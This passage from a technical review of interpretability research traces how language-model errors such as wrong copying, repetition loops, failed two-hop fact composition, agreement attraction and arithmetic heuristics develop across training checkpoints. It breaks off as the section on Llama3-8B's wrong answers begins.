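The study also shows that attention heads don't all develop in one phase change. Induction heads appeared in OLMo after 23 billion tokens, but attention sinks didn't make up half of the model's heads until somewhere between 117 and 264 billion. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that even a single type of head can acquire its attention pattern and its function at different times. At step 1,000 of OLMo's training, ablating the heads that would become attention sinks already reduced accuracy, although they barely attended to the first token.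 In Pythia, previous-token heads had their usual pattern by step 512 but not the expected function, perhaps because the induction heads that use their output had not yet formed.

### Wrong copying

In the data from Olsson and colleagues, the models began to make a new mistake during the phase change. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". During the phase change, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" again. They generally became worse at predicting a token when the text departed from an earlier sequence.

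An induction head would make exactly this mistake, and in small attention-only models, ablation links induction heads to the overall change in predictions. But those ablations measured effects across thousands of tokens. The explanation would pass the mechanism test for this error only if ablating the heads made "Potter" more likely again. The experiments by Aoyama and colleagues also suggest that the error arises because text repeats itself reliably enough for copying to improve predictions on average, so the model copies and gets the exceptions wrong. Nobody seems to have changed the reliability of repeated pairs and measured the effect on this error.

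It is also a mild sort of mistake. A person who had met Mrs Dursley twice might well expect her a third time.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied a more obvious failure, in which a model tends to give a false label when similar examples in the prompt have false labels. The study found a small number of "false induction heads" in the later layers that attend to those labels and make the model more likely to repeat them. Ablating these heads reduced the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect prompts by an average of 38.9 per cent, while ablating random heads barely helped. This is good evidence for part of the mechanism, but the study did not use checkpoints to find out when the heads formed.

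*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a narrower error. GPT-2 sometimes wrongly answered "brown" to questions about the colours of objects, because one copying head was too active whenever brown appeared in the question. That head was not an induction head, and the study did not trace it through training.

Training data can also damage copying in general. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that models trained on data in which half the material was repeated could become much worse at continuing a paragraph already in their context. The repetition also weakened the attention pattern that defines induction heads. The cause is clear because the researchers changed the data themselves, but the damage was a broad loss of ability.

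### Runaway repetition

Language models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. Induction heads are an obvious possible cause, because every repetition adds another copy for them to continue. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) attributed the repetition to these heads and proposed limiting their influence, but the paper was marked as withdrawn in December 2025.

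The remaining evidence is mixed. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 sentences and always took the most likely next token. The text became repetitive in 82 per cent of cases. The researchers then gave the models each repeated phrase twice to prompt the same loop by copying. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, two heads contributed strongly to both kinds of loop, but in the spontaneous loops they did so only after a couple of repetitions. Many other heads contributed a little to the spontaneous loops. Copying may therefore help to sustain a loop that something else started. The researchers measured what each head's output favoured but did not ablate the heads to see whether the loops stopped.

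*Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers containing induction heads with those containing neurons linked to repetition. The two sets of layers overlapped in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. In GPT-2, ablating induction heads has increased repetition over short distances. Removing them could also impair useful in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines this trade-off by ablating the heads and the neurons separately and together.

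Other researchers look for the origin of the loops in the training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on data sorted by how repetitive it was. More repetitive data led to more repetitive output, and blocking attention to repeated words during training provided evidence that the link was causal.

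Vera Zúñiga's comparison of 17 finished models suggests that the data are not the whole explanation. Zúñiga repeatedly fed each model its last two tokens, took the most likely next one and recorded whether the model ended up repeating a single token forever. From 96 random starting pairs, this happened 43 per cent of the time in a small Pythia model but only 5 per cent in a GPT-Neo model of similar size, although both had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models also differed in their training schedules and other settings, so the comparison cannot identify the cause, and the test is far removed from ordinary writing.

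None of these studies traced repetition loops through training checkpoints, though several used Pythia, whose checkpoints are public. It is therefore still unknown whether runaway repetition begins when induction heads form.

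## Delayed generalisation in modular addition and two-step reasoning

Induction heads start to improve a model's predictions while they are forming, but in some small transformers a useful circuit develops for thousands of steps with little visible effect on new inputs. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly while failing on everything else, and only much later gets new examples right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022, and researchers call it grokking. To explain it, two later studies examined the internals of networks at successive checkpoints, one using a network that learns to add and the other a network that learns to combine facts but keeps failing on some of them.

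### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 is 130 − 113, or 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

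The finished network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* is at

angle = 360° × *k* × *a* / 113

At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 60 is at 156° and 70 is at 242°. These add up to 398°, or 38°, which is also the position of 17. The network does not store the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. Its attention heads and neurons combine these using a standard identity:

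cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

One frequency is not enough to separate the answers clearly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is at 35°, only 3° from the right one, so its score is almost as high. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies:

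| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network weights some frequencies more than others, but a weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) discusses earlier work reporting that other training settings can lead to qualitatively different circuits.

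### Progress that test accuracy hides

Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished circuit worked, they looked for it at earlier checkpoints using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for sums it had memorised.

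These measures divided training into three phases:

- Memorisation lasted until epoch 1,400. The excluded loss fell together with the training loss, so the network was learning the training sums without the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation lasted until epoch 9,400. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- Cleanup lasted until epoch 14,000. The network lost its memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

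The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the circuit had formed. Before the jump, the remains of the memorised solution interfered with the circuit, and the network did better on new sums when the researchers kept only the five frequencies. This interference explains some of the network's wrong answers, but these errors were temporary, and their only known distinguishing feature is that the network had not trained on those sums.

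The researchers also found that the network never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions that need less total weight. Dropout could replace it, but only at some settings. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later analysis of two-layer networks, also concludes that weight decay removes the unneeded frequencies.

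This account passes all three tests for a correct behaviour, and few explanations of any learned behaviour are as complete. But it took a lot of manual work on one very simple task, and it could not be used to predict when the jump would come.

Grokking may also occur in language models, although they are rarely trained on the same text thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMoE and reports that delayed generalisation happened at different times for different groups of data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), small models became accurate first on grammatical examples they had been exposed to in their training text, and later on held-out ones.

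### Combining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a network that has to combine two facts without writing out the step between them. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". Michelle, the bridge entity, connects the two facts but does not appear in the question.

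The researchers invented 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and trained the network on each fact individually. They also trained it on combined examples, which they made from only 95 per cent of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5 per cent (the isolated facts) never appeared in a combination. The main experiment used 7.2 combined examples for each practised fact, or about 274,000 in all.

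An eight-layer transformer had learned over 99 per cent of the training data by about step 14,000, but up to then it had never correctly answered more than 9.2 per cent of new combinations of facts it had practised combining. Its accuracy on these became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Even after two million steps, it never learned to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training, although it could recall each one. This error is systematic, because how a fact appeared in training predicts whether the network can use it in a combination.

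### How the circuit formed

Wang and colleagues examined the network at successive checkpoints with two methods. The logit lens converts the activations at a given layer into the token they would predict if the network stopped there. Causal tracing tests whether those activations affect the answer. To do this, they ran the network on a question, then again with one token replaced so that the answer changed. They copied the activations at one place from the second run into the first and checked whether the first run's answer changed.

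In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the bridge entity is readable at the position of the first relation ("wife" in the example). The upper layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 when grokking began, but changing those activations then had little effect on the answer. The effect grew as the network learned to handle new combinations. The network probably memorised the combined examples first and built the second lookup later.

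The researchers attribute this change to the amount each solution has to store. Memorising everything requires storing 40,000 single facts and 274,000 combined ones. The circuit needs to store at most 80,000 facts, with one copy of each single fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner. Adding more combined examples per fact, which increases the amount memorisation has to store, had the same effect. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished learning the training data.

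*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the idea that grokking is the sudden arrival of a new way of reasoning. It found that networks that use the same weights in several layers followed the same path to the answer whether or not they had grokked. On this account, the circuit exists before grokking, and grokking gradually brings more facts into it.

### Facts missing from the upper layers

The two copies also suggest why the network fails to combine isolated facts. Training encourages the network to store a fact in the upper layers only if it appears as the second fact in some combination. If "Michelle was born in 1964" is an isolated fact, the network stores it only in the lower layers. The network can work out in those layers that Barack's wife is Michelle, but it then needs her year of birth in the upper layers, which do not contain it, and information cannot go back down. Wang and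 colleagues confirmed that layer 5 contained the right bridge entity even on questions that required combining isolated facts.

A test of the explanation used a network whose first four layers shared their weights with the last four, so anything stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. This network did learn to combine isolated facts, although much more slowly than practised ones.

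The same explanation accounts for the network's success at another task. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to compare two entities, for example by age, and this time kept 10 per cent of the facts out of the combined examples. After grokking, the network could compare entities using isolated facts as well as practised ones. Because neither age depends on the other, the lower layers can look up both at the same time and the upper layers can compare them, so the network needs only one copy of each fact. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the shared weights, but it shows that ordinary transformers can use isolated facts when they do not need them in the upper layers.

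### Applying the three tests

The original study is weakest on mechanism. Its causal tracing covered questions that the network answered correctly. For wrong answers, the study showed that the first lookup worked, so the second probably failed, but this does not prove that the fact is missing from the upper layers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced the failure and provided more direct evidence. They tested practised and isolated facts in each position, with these results:

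| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact had to be a practised one. The researchers then retrained just the upper layers of an ordinary network on the isolated facts, presented as the internal activations those layers would receive during a combination. The network became much better at the combinations it had been getting wrong without being shown any new ones, which links the error to the upper layers.

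Zhang and colleagues describe the fault slightly differently. When the network recalls an isolated fact on its own, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on, not to work it out from an entity and a relation. On either account, the upper layers cannot perform the second lookup for that fact.

The checkpoints show when the circuit for practised facts formed. The error was present from the start, when the network failed on almost all new combinations. Grokking then removed it for practised facts but not for the others. This history shows why the correction never reached some facts. A search through the checkpoints for a faulty neuron or head would have found none whose appearance could be dated.

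The evidence on the cause is strong because changing either the architecture or the data removes the error. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports an experiment that kept an ordinary architecture but presented every fact a second time with a placeholder token in front. This moved the fact into the position that the second fact occupies in a combined question. In a smaller version of the task with 200 entities, the network learned to combine isolated facts without ever seeing them combined. The failure remained when only the isolated facts, and not the practised ones, appeared in the new format. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the architecture does not make the failure inevitable. Their conclusion is compatible with the original explanation if the error requires both separate weights in the upper layers and data that never train those layers on the isolated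 facts.

Together, these studies pass all three tests for a systematic error. But the researchers built this error in by choosing which facts to leave out of the combinations, so they knew where to look for it, as Pawlak did with the damaged image categories.

### The cost of a simple setting

The facts in these experiments were random, so the network could not infer one from another. In most of the experiments, each entity was a single token, although splitting names into two tokens did not change the main result. Wang and colleagues trained the network to predict only the last entity in each example, whereas a language model learns to predict every token.

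*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) removed this last simplification. It first showed that sharing weights between layers is not always enough. A network with shared weights correctly answered no more than 1.2 per cent of questions about isolated facts, whether it learned to predict every token or only the answer. This was probably because it had two or four combined examples per fact, compared with 12.6 in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

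They then designed networks that pass the bridge entity to the second lookup in the form it would have as an input token. One of these networks averaged 99 per cent final accuracy on isolated facts when it was trained only on answers. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy averaged 78 per cent at its peak and fell to 49 per cent by the end of training. During the decline the network could still recall both facts and usually found the bridge entity, so the fault was in the second lookup.

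This is closer to the kind of history that checkpoints are supposed to explain, because the network learned an ability and then began making mistakes again. Zhang and Chen also found part of the cause. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the targets for unpredictable tokens with ideal probabilities. When they also stopped training the network on the tokens before the answer in combined sentences, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent in all six runs. They do not know how learning to predict those tokens damages the second lookup.

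### Pretrained language models

The failure also occurs outside artificial languages. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on controlled natural-language text. The models recalled single facts with 97 per cent accuracy but could combine them only for people who had appeared in combined contexts during pretraining. The researchers tried nine ways of rewriting the data, and none extended the ability to other people.

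*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This fits the explanation that models fail for lack of practice, since they may have seen a familiar fact in many combinations during pretraining. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers a related explanation, that fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to produce, while the second lookup requires reading it as an entity.

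Large models do better with facts they learned in pretraining. In January 2026, Redwood Research published tests in which models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One two-fact question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-fact questions and 34 per cent of three-fact questions, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. These models still made many mistakes, but nobody outside the companies can check which facts appeared in combinations in their training data, so the errors may have a different cause.

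It is also unclear whether pretrained models look up facts in the same order as the small networks. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. For three-fact questions, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate entities became readable there only around layers 18 and 15. An explanation that requires the bridge entity to appear in the lower layers and the answer in the upper ones may not apply to such a model.

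*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports the idea that the second lookup starts too late. In the pretrained model it analysed, many of the facts for this lookup were stored in layers 20 to 31. When the model answered wrongly, information about the bridge entity arrived only at layer 28, so the model could use only the facts stored from that layer on. It then tended to give the bridge entity itself as the answer, as if it had replied "Michelle" when asked for a year of birth. This systematic error has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence comes from a finished model rather than from training checkpoints.

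*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested whether checkpoints of the pretrained model OLMo 2 could repeat a given token, because the paper suggests that this ability may link the two lookups. Nobody seems to have traced the tendency to answer with the bridge entity through a pretrained model's checkpoints.

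## Subject–verb agreement errors in language models

In the last experiments, researchers made small networks fail to combine facts by arranging the training data. Ordinary language models make a well-known mistake in subject–verb agreement without any such arrangement. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should continue with "is", because the subject is "key". Sometimes it gives "are" a higher probability, as if "cabinets" were the subject. People make the same mistake, which linguists call agreement attraction. The noun that causes it (here "cabinets") is called the attractor.

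Subject–verb agreement errors are systematic, because models make them mostly when another noun, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. *BLiMP* (2019), a widely used set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, reports that attractors reduce the accuracy of older recurrent networks and of some transformers. They also consistently cause errors in a model that only counts short sequences of words, which suggests that the errors are related to relying on nearby words.

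### Splitting up the test sentences

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked the error through the training of the PolyPythia models, with ten runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each checkpoint they gave the model the start of a sentence and counted it as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the right form of the verb than to the wrong one. They calculated accuracy separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

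To see why this matters, suppose that a model knows nothing about subjects. It might always choose the more common verb form, "is", or it might match the verb to the nearest noun:

| Start of sentence | Correct verb | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | is | right | right |
| The keys | are | wrong | right |
| The key to the cabinet | is | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets | is | right | wrong |
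| The keys to the cabinet | are | wrong | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | wrong | right |

Each heuristic gets two of the four longer sentences right. If a model switched from one heuristic to the other, it would get different sentences wrong, but its average accuracy on the four would stay at 50 per cent.

At first, the PolyPythia models preferred "is" after almost every phrase, which is the only reason they chose the right verb after "The key to the cabinets". Between about steps 128 and 512, they became much better at choosing the verb after phrases like "The keys" and "The keys to the cabinets", but much worse after ones like "The key to the cabinets". After that, they generally improved on every type of phrase. The attraction error therefore appeared while the models were getting better at agreement overall.

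### Word frequency and nearby words

Other verbs showed the opposite pattern. The models first preferred "know" to "knows", and then got worse at sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, such as "The athletes near the bike". This fits the verb frequencies in the Pile, the models' training text, which contains "is" about 2.1 billion times and "are" 0.8 billion times, but "know" 131 million times and "knows" 11 million. A general preference for singular verbs would not explain the reversal. The models' preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than for the other verbs, and that pair also has the smallest frequency ratio, about two to one.

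Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models learn token frequencies first, then common pairs, as Ge and colleagues also proposed, and then longer sequences. This might also explain why the pattern came later for verbs such as "admires", which the models split into two tokens. To match the second token to the noun, a model has to look back two tokens instead of one. However, the result for these verbs depends on the scoring method. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, which puts words with more tokens at a disadvantage. When they averaged the log-probabilities instead, the two-token singular form always scored higher after the early stages of training.

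The sequence of heuristics is probably not unique to Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that all the models went through phases in which their predictions matched the statistics of progressively longer word sequences.

The models may make these errors for different reasons than people do. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), attraction reliably affects human reading only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical. In the PolyPythia models, the type of sentence that went from right to wrong depended on which verb form was more common.

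Michaelov and Arnett did not change the training data, so their evidence for these causes is correlational. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) comes closer to testing cause. It trained several BERT models to isolate the effect of verb frequency, and concluded that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but struggles to overcome strong expectations from its training data. Predictable word pairs may also help a network learn the rule. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) varied how predictably subjects and verbs were paired in artificial training text, and found a range of variability in which networks learned agreement robustly. A direct test of the nearest-noun heuristic would vary how often the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject.

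All the evidence from the PolyPythia models is behavioural. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun might have a feature for "the last noun was plural", or it might have stored thousands of separate pairs such as "cabinets are". Both would give the same answers on these tests. The tests also don't show whether the correct rule later replaced the heuristic or just outweighs it most of the time. If the heuristic is still present, it could cause the finished model's errors.

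### Features that affect the choice of verb

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied three larger models, each with about a billion weights. They used crosscoders to match features in a middle layer across checkpoints, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice of verb. For Pythia, they compared checkpoints at about 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). If the larger model learned on the same schedule as the PolyPythia models, the attraction error appeared between the first two checkpoints.

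Their measure starts from the model's preference for the wrong verb:

*m* = ln(probability of the wrong verb) − ln(probability of the correct verb)

A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the feature is ablated:

indirect effect = *m* with the feature ablated − *m* normally

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet". Then *m* is ln(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.10. If ablating a feature for plural nouns changes both probabilities to 0.4, *m* becomes 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. The effect is positive if the feature supported the correct verb and negative if it supported the wrong one.

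To find out when a feature mattered, the researchers calculated its relative indirect effect, the share of its total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

share at checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints compared

They estimated the effects from gradients because ablating each of the 16,384 features separately would have taken much longer. They then ablated the ten most important features for each type of test to check the estimates. For Pythia, the average rank correlation between the relative effects and the ablation results was 0.945, compared with 0.787 for a similar measure based on decoder norms.

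Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests rose from near chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. It learned irregular plurals such as "octopi" before it could handle sentences with distracting nouns. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features detected particular words or parts of words, such as "man", "woman" or the ending "-ists". By 4 billion, broader features had appeared, including one for plural nouns that refer to people. Features continued to change after accuracy had levelled off. A feature that detects prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at the final checkpoint. OLMo's features showed a similar shift from specific words to more abstract categories, but the shift took longer.

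### Right and wrong answers

These results describe how agreement features develop but do not explain the model's errors. The study averages each feature's effect over all the test sentences and does not separately analyse those the model gets wrong. It does plot the features with the most negative effects. These are plausible causes of errors, because ablating them should make the correct verb more likely, but the study does not connect them to particular wrong answers. The relative measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so it cannot show whether a feature has begun to help or hurt agreement.

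Averaging could even hide the feature that causes the attraction error. Suppose a feature for "the last noun was plural" has an effect of +1 on "The keys" and −1 on "The key to the cabinets". Its average effect over equal numbers of these sentences is zero, so it appears irrelevant to agreement. Ranking features only on sentences with distracting nouns would avoid this problem. The researchers ranked features separately for each type of test, but used those rankings to validate their measure, not to explain errors.

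### Changing attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in training. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers chose the best head for each relation and measured how often its strongest attention linked a word to the one it depends on grammatically. This score jumped early in training, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly.

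The order of events suggests that syntactic attention helps a model to learn grammar. But among the 25 finished MultiBERTs, those with more of it did not have better grammar scores. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new BERT models with an extra term in the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses it, while a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

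| Syntactic attention | Usual loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the model's grammar score by 7 percentage points. The penalty also raised its loss, so the model may have been worse overall. However, the model with promoted attention had an even higher loss and no drop in its grammar score, so suppression probably harmed grammar more specifically.

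The paper's claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is a little too strong. With that attention suppressed, the model could still handle many of the tests, scoring above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. From about step 6,000 it seemed to develop another strategy, which relied more on distant words and less on grammatical neighbours. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammatical ability.

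The effect of suppression also depended on when it stopped. Brief suppression at the start slightly improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training. If suppression lasted much longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came. Ending suppression while the model was acquiring its other strategy had the worst results, and that model did worse than the others on every category of grammar except ellipsis (sentences that leave words out).

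This experiment passes much of the cause test for general grammatical ability, because the researchers changed the objective and got a different result. It is much weaker evidence about attraction, because the BLiMP score averages 67 kinds of test and only a small share of them include distracting nouns. The suppressed model could have lost its 7 points without making any more attraction errors.

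### Heads that look responsible

One hypothesis is that a model chooses the wrong verb when the attention heads that normally attend to the subject attend to the attractor instead. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested a related idea in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has four heads that tend to attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced all four to attend only to the attractor. Given "The flower by the bed is", a model that treats "bed" as the subject should prefer "made" to "blooming".

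The researchers scored the model's choices on a scale where 1 means it treats the true subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the other noun as the subject. The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, a drop not significantly larger than the one from redirecting four random heads. On a second measure, based on every possible next word, the subject–verb heads did have a larger effect than the random heads.

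These sentences already contain the verb, so the experiment did not test whether the model would choose "is" or "are". Still, the result makes it risky to blame an attraction error on a head just because that head attends to the wrong noun. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model may carry the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training and are now vestigial. The second possibility would fit the BERT experiment well, but they could not test it because GPT-2's checkpoints are not public.

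### Combining the evidence

The PolyPythia, crosscoder and BERT studies suggest that a model first follows word frequency, then the nearest noun, and later develops features and attention patterns that help it find the subject. Attraction errors may remain where the nearest-noun heuristic still outweighs these later mechanisms, but none of the three studies tests this. Their results also cannot simply be combined, because BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas Pythia has to predict the verb from the words before it. The behavioural phases seem to be similar across models, but different structures could produce them.

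Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, come closest to studying the behaviour and the mechanism in the same models. They used the one-billion-weight Pythia model, which also appears in the crosscoder study, and the ten 410-million-weight runs that Michaelov and Arnett had tested. They gave the models pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both phrases.

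Every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right up to step 512. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the models always preferring singular verbs, whereas Michaelov and Arnett found that the nearest noun was already influencing the choice of verb by then. The pair score cannot show which explanation is right, because the two sentences in a pair end in the same noun, so either heuristic gives them the same verb and gets the pair wrong.

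To find the circuit, the researchers ranked neurons at the subject by how much they supported the correct verb, then tested the top neurons by causal tracing between the two sentences of a pair and by ablation. In the billion-weight model, accounting for at least half of the model's preference on both tests took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The same neurons tended to remain important, but the heads changed. Early on, two heads carried most of the information about the subject's number to the verb, and later a different head did. In the finished model, 18 neurons and that later head carried most of the agreement signal. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in another finished model, where one head writes the subject's number along a single direction and later neurons read it.

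Accuracy fell slightly while the circuit was changing. The billion-weight model got 2 of the 192 pairs wrong at step 2,000 and 10 wrong at the end of training, so its accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. The median for the smaller models fell from 96.9 to 91.7 per cent. The errors at the end involved nouns that differed in number from the subject, so the attraction error had nearly disappeared and then partly returned.

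The smaller circuit or the change of heads might have caused the decline, which Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious", but the timing alone cannot show this. Their method ranks neurons by how much they support the correct verb, so it is not designed to find neurons that support the wrong one. Someone could rank the neurons again on the ten wrong pairs, at the position of the misleading noun, and ablate those that favour the wrong verb. Doing this at successive checkpoints would show whether the late errors come from the early nearest-noun heuristic or from something that formed after step 2,000.

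## Arithmetic errors in language models

A sum has hundreds of possible wrong answers, whereas a choice between "is" and "are" has only one, so the size of an arithmetic mistake may offer a clue to its source. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined both wrong answers and training checkpoints, which few studies have done. On their account, a language model that has to answer immediately does arithmetic by combining many heuristics, each of which narrows down the answer a little. They found neither a general method, such as the rotation that a small network learned for modular addition, nor a memorised table of answers.

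### Adding up small votes

Most of the work concerned Llama3-8B, a Meta model that represents every whole number below 1,000 as a single token. Given the prompt "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the model then together produce the answer there. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the problem and slightly raises the scores of certain numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

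No single neuron has to identify 158. Suppose that the range neuron and three others of the kinds the researchers found each add one point to every number that fits their pattern:

| Pattern | 158 | 168 | 153 | 156 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
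| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four patterns. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even. These neurons often pass this information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

The model could still do arithmetic when the researchers fixed all but about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers at their average activations. The important neurons partly differed between operations. For each operation, an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one heuristic.

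The matching rule was fairly generous. If 1,000 problems fitted a heuristic, the procedure took the 1,000 problems to which the neuron contributed most and accepted the match if at least 600 of them fitted the heuristic. A neuron could therefore count as a detector for even numbers but miss many problems that contain them, and such gaps might cause errors.

Nikankin and colleagues used ablation to test whether the heuristics mattered. When they ablated all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The model still solved most of the affected problems, partly because other heuristics also supported the right answer. The researchers then took one problem at a time and ablated neurons from several of the heuristics that fitted it. This reduced accuracy far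 more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. Together these results are good evidence that the model uses these heuristics to reach correct answers.

### Wrong answers in Llama3-8B

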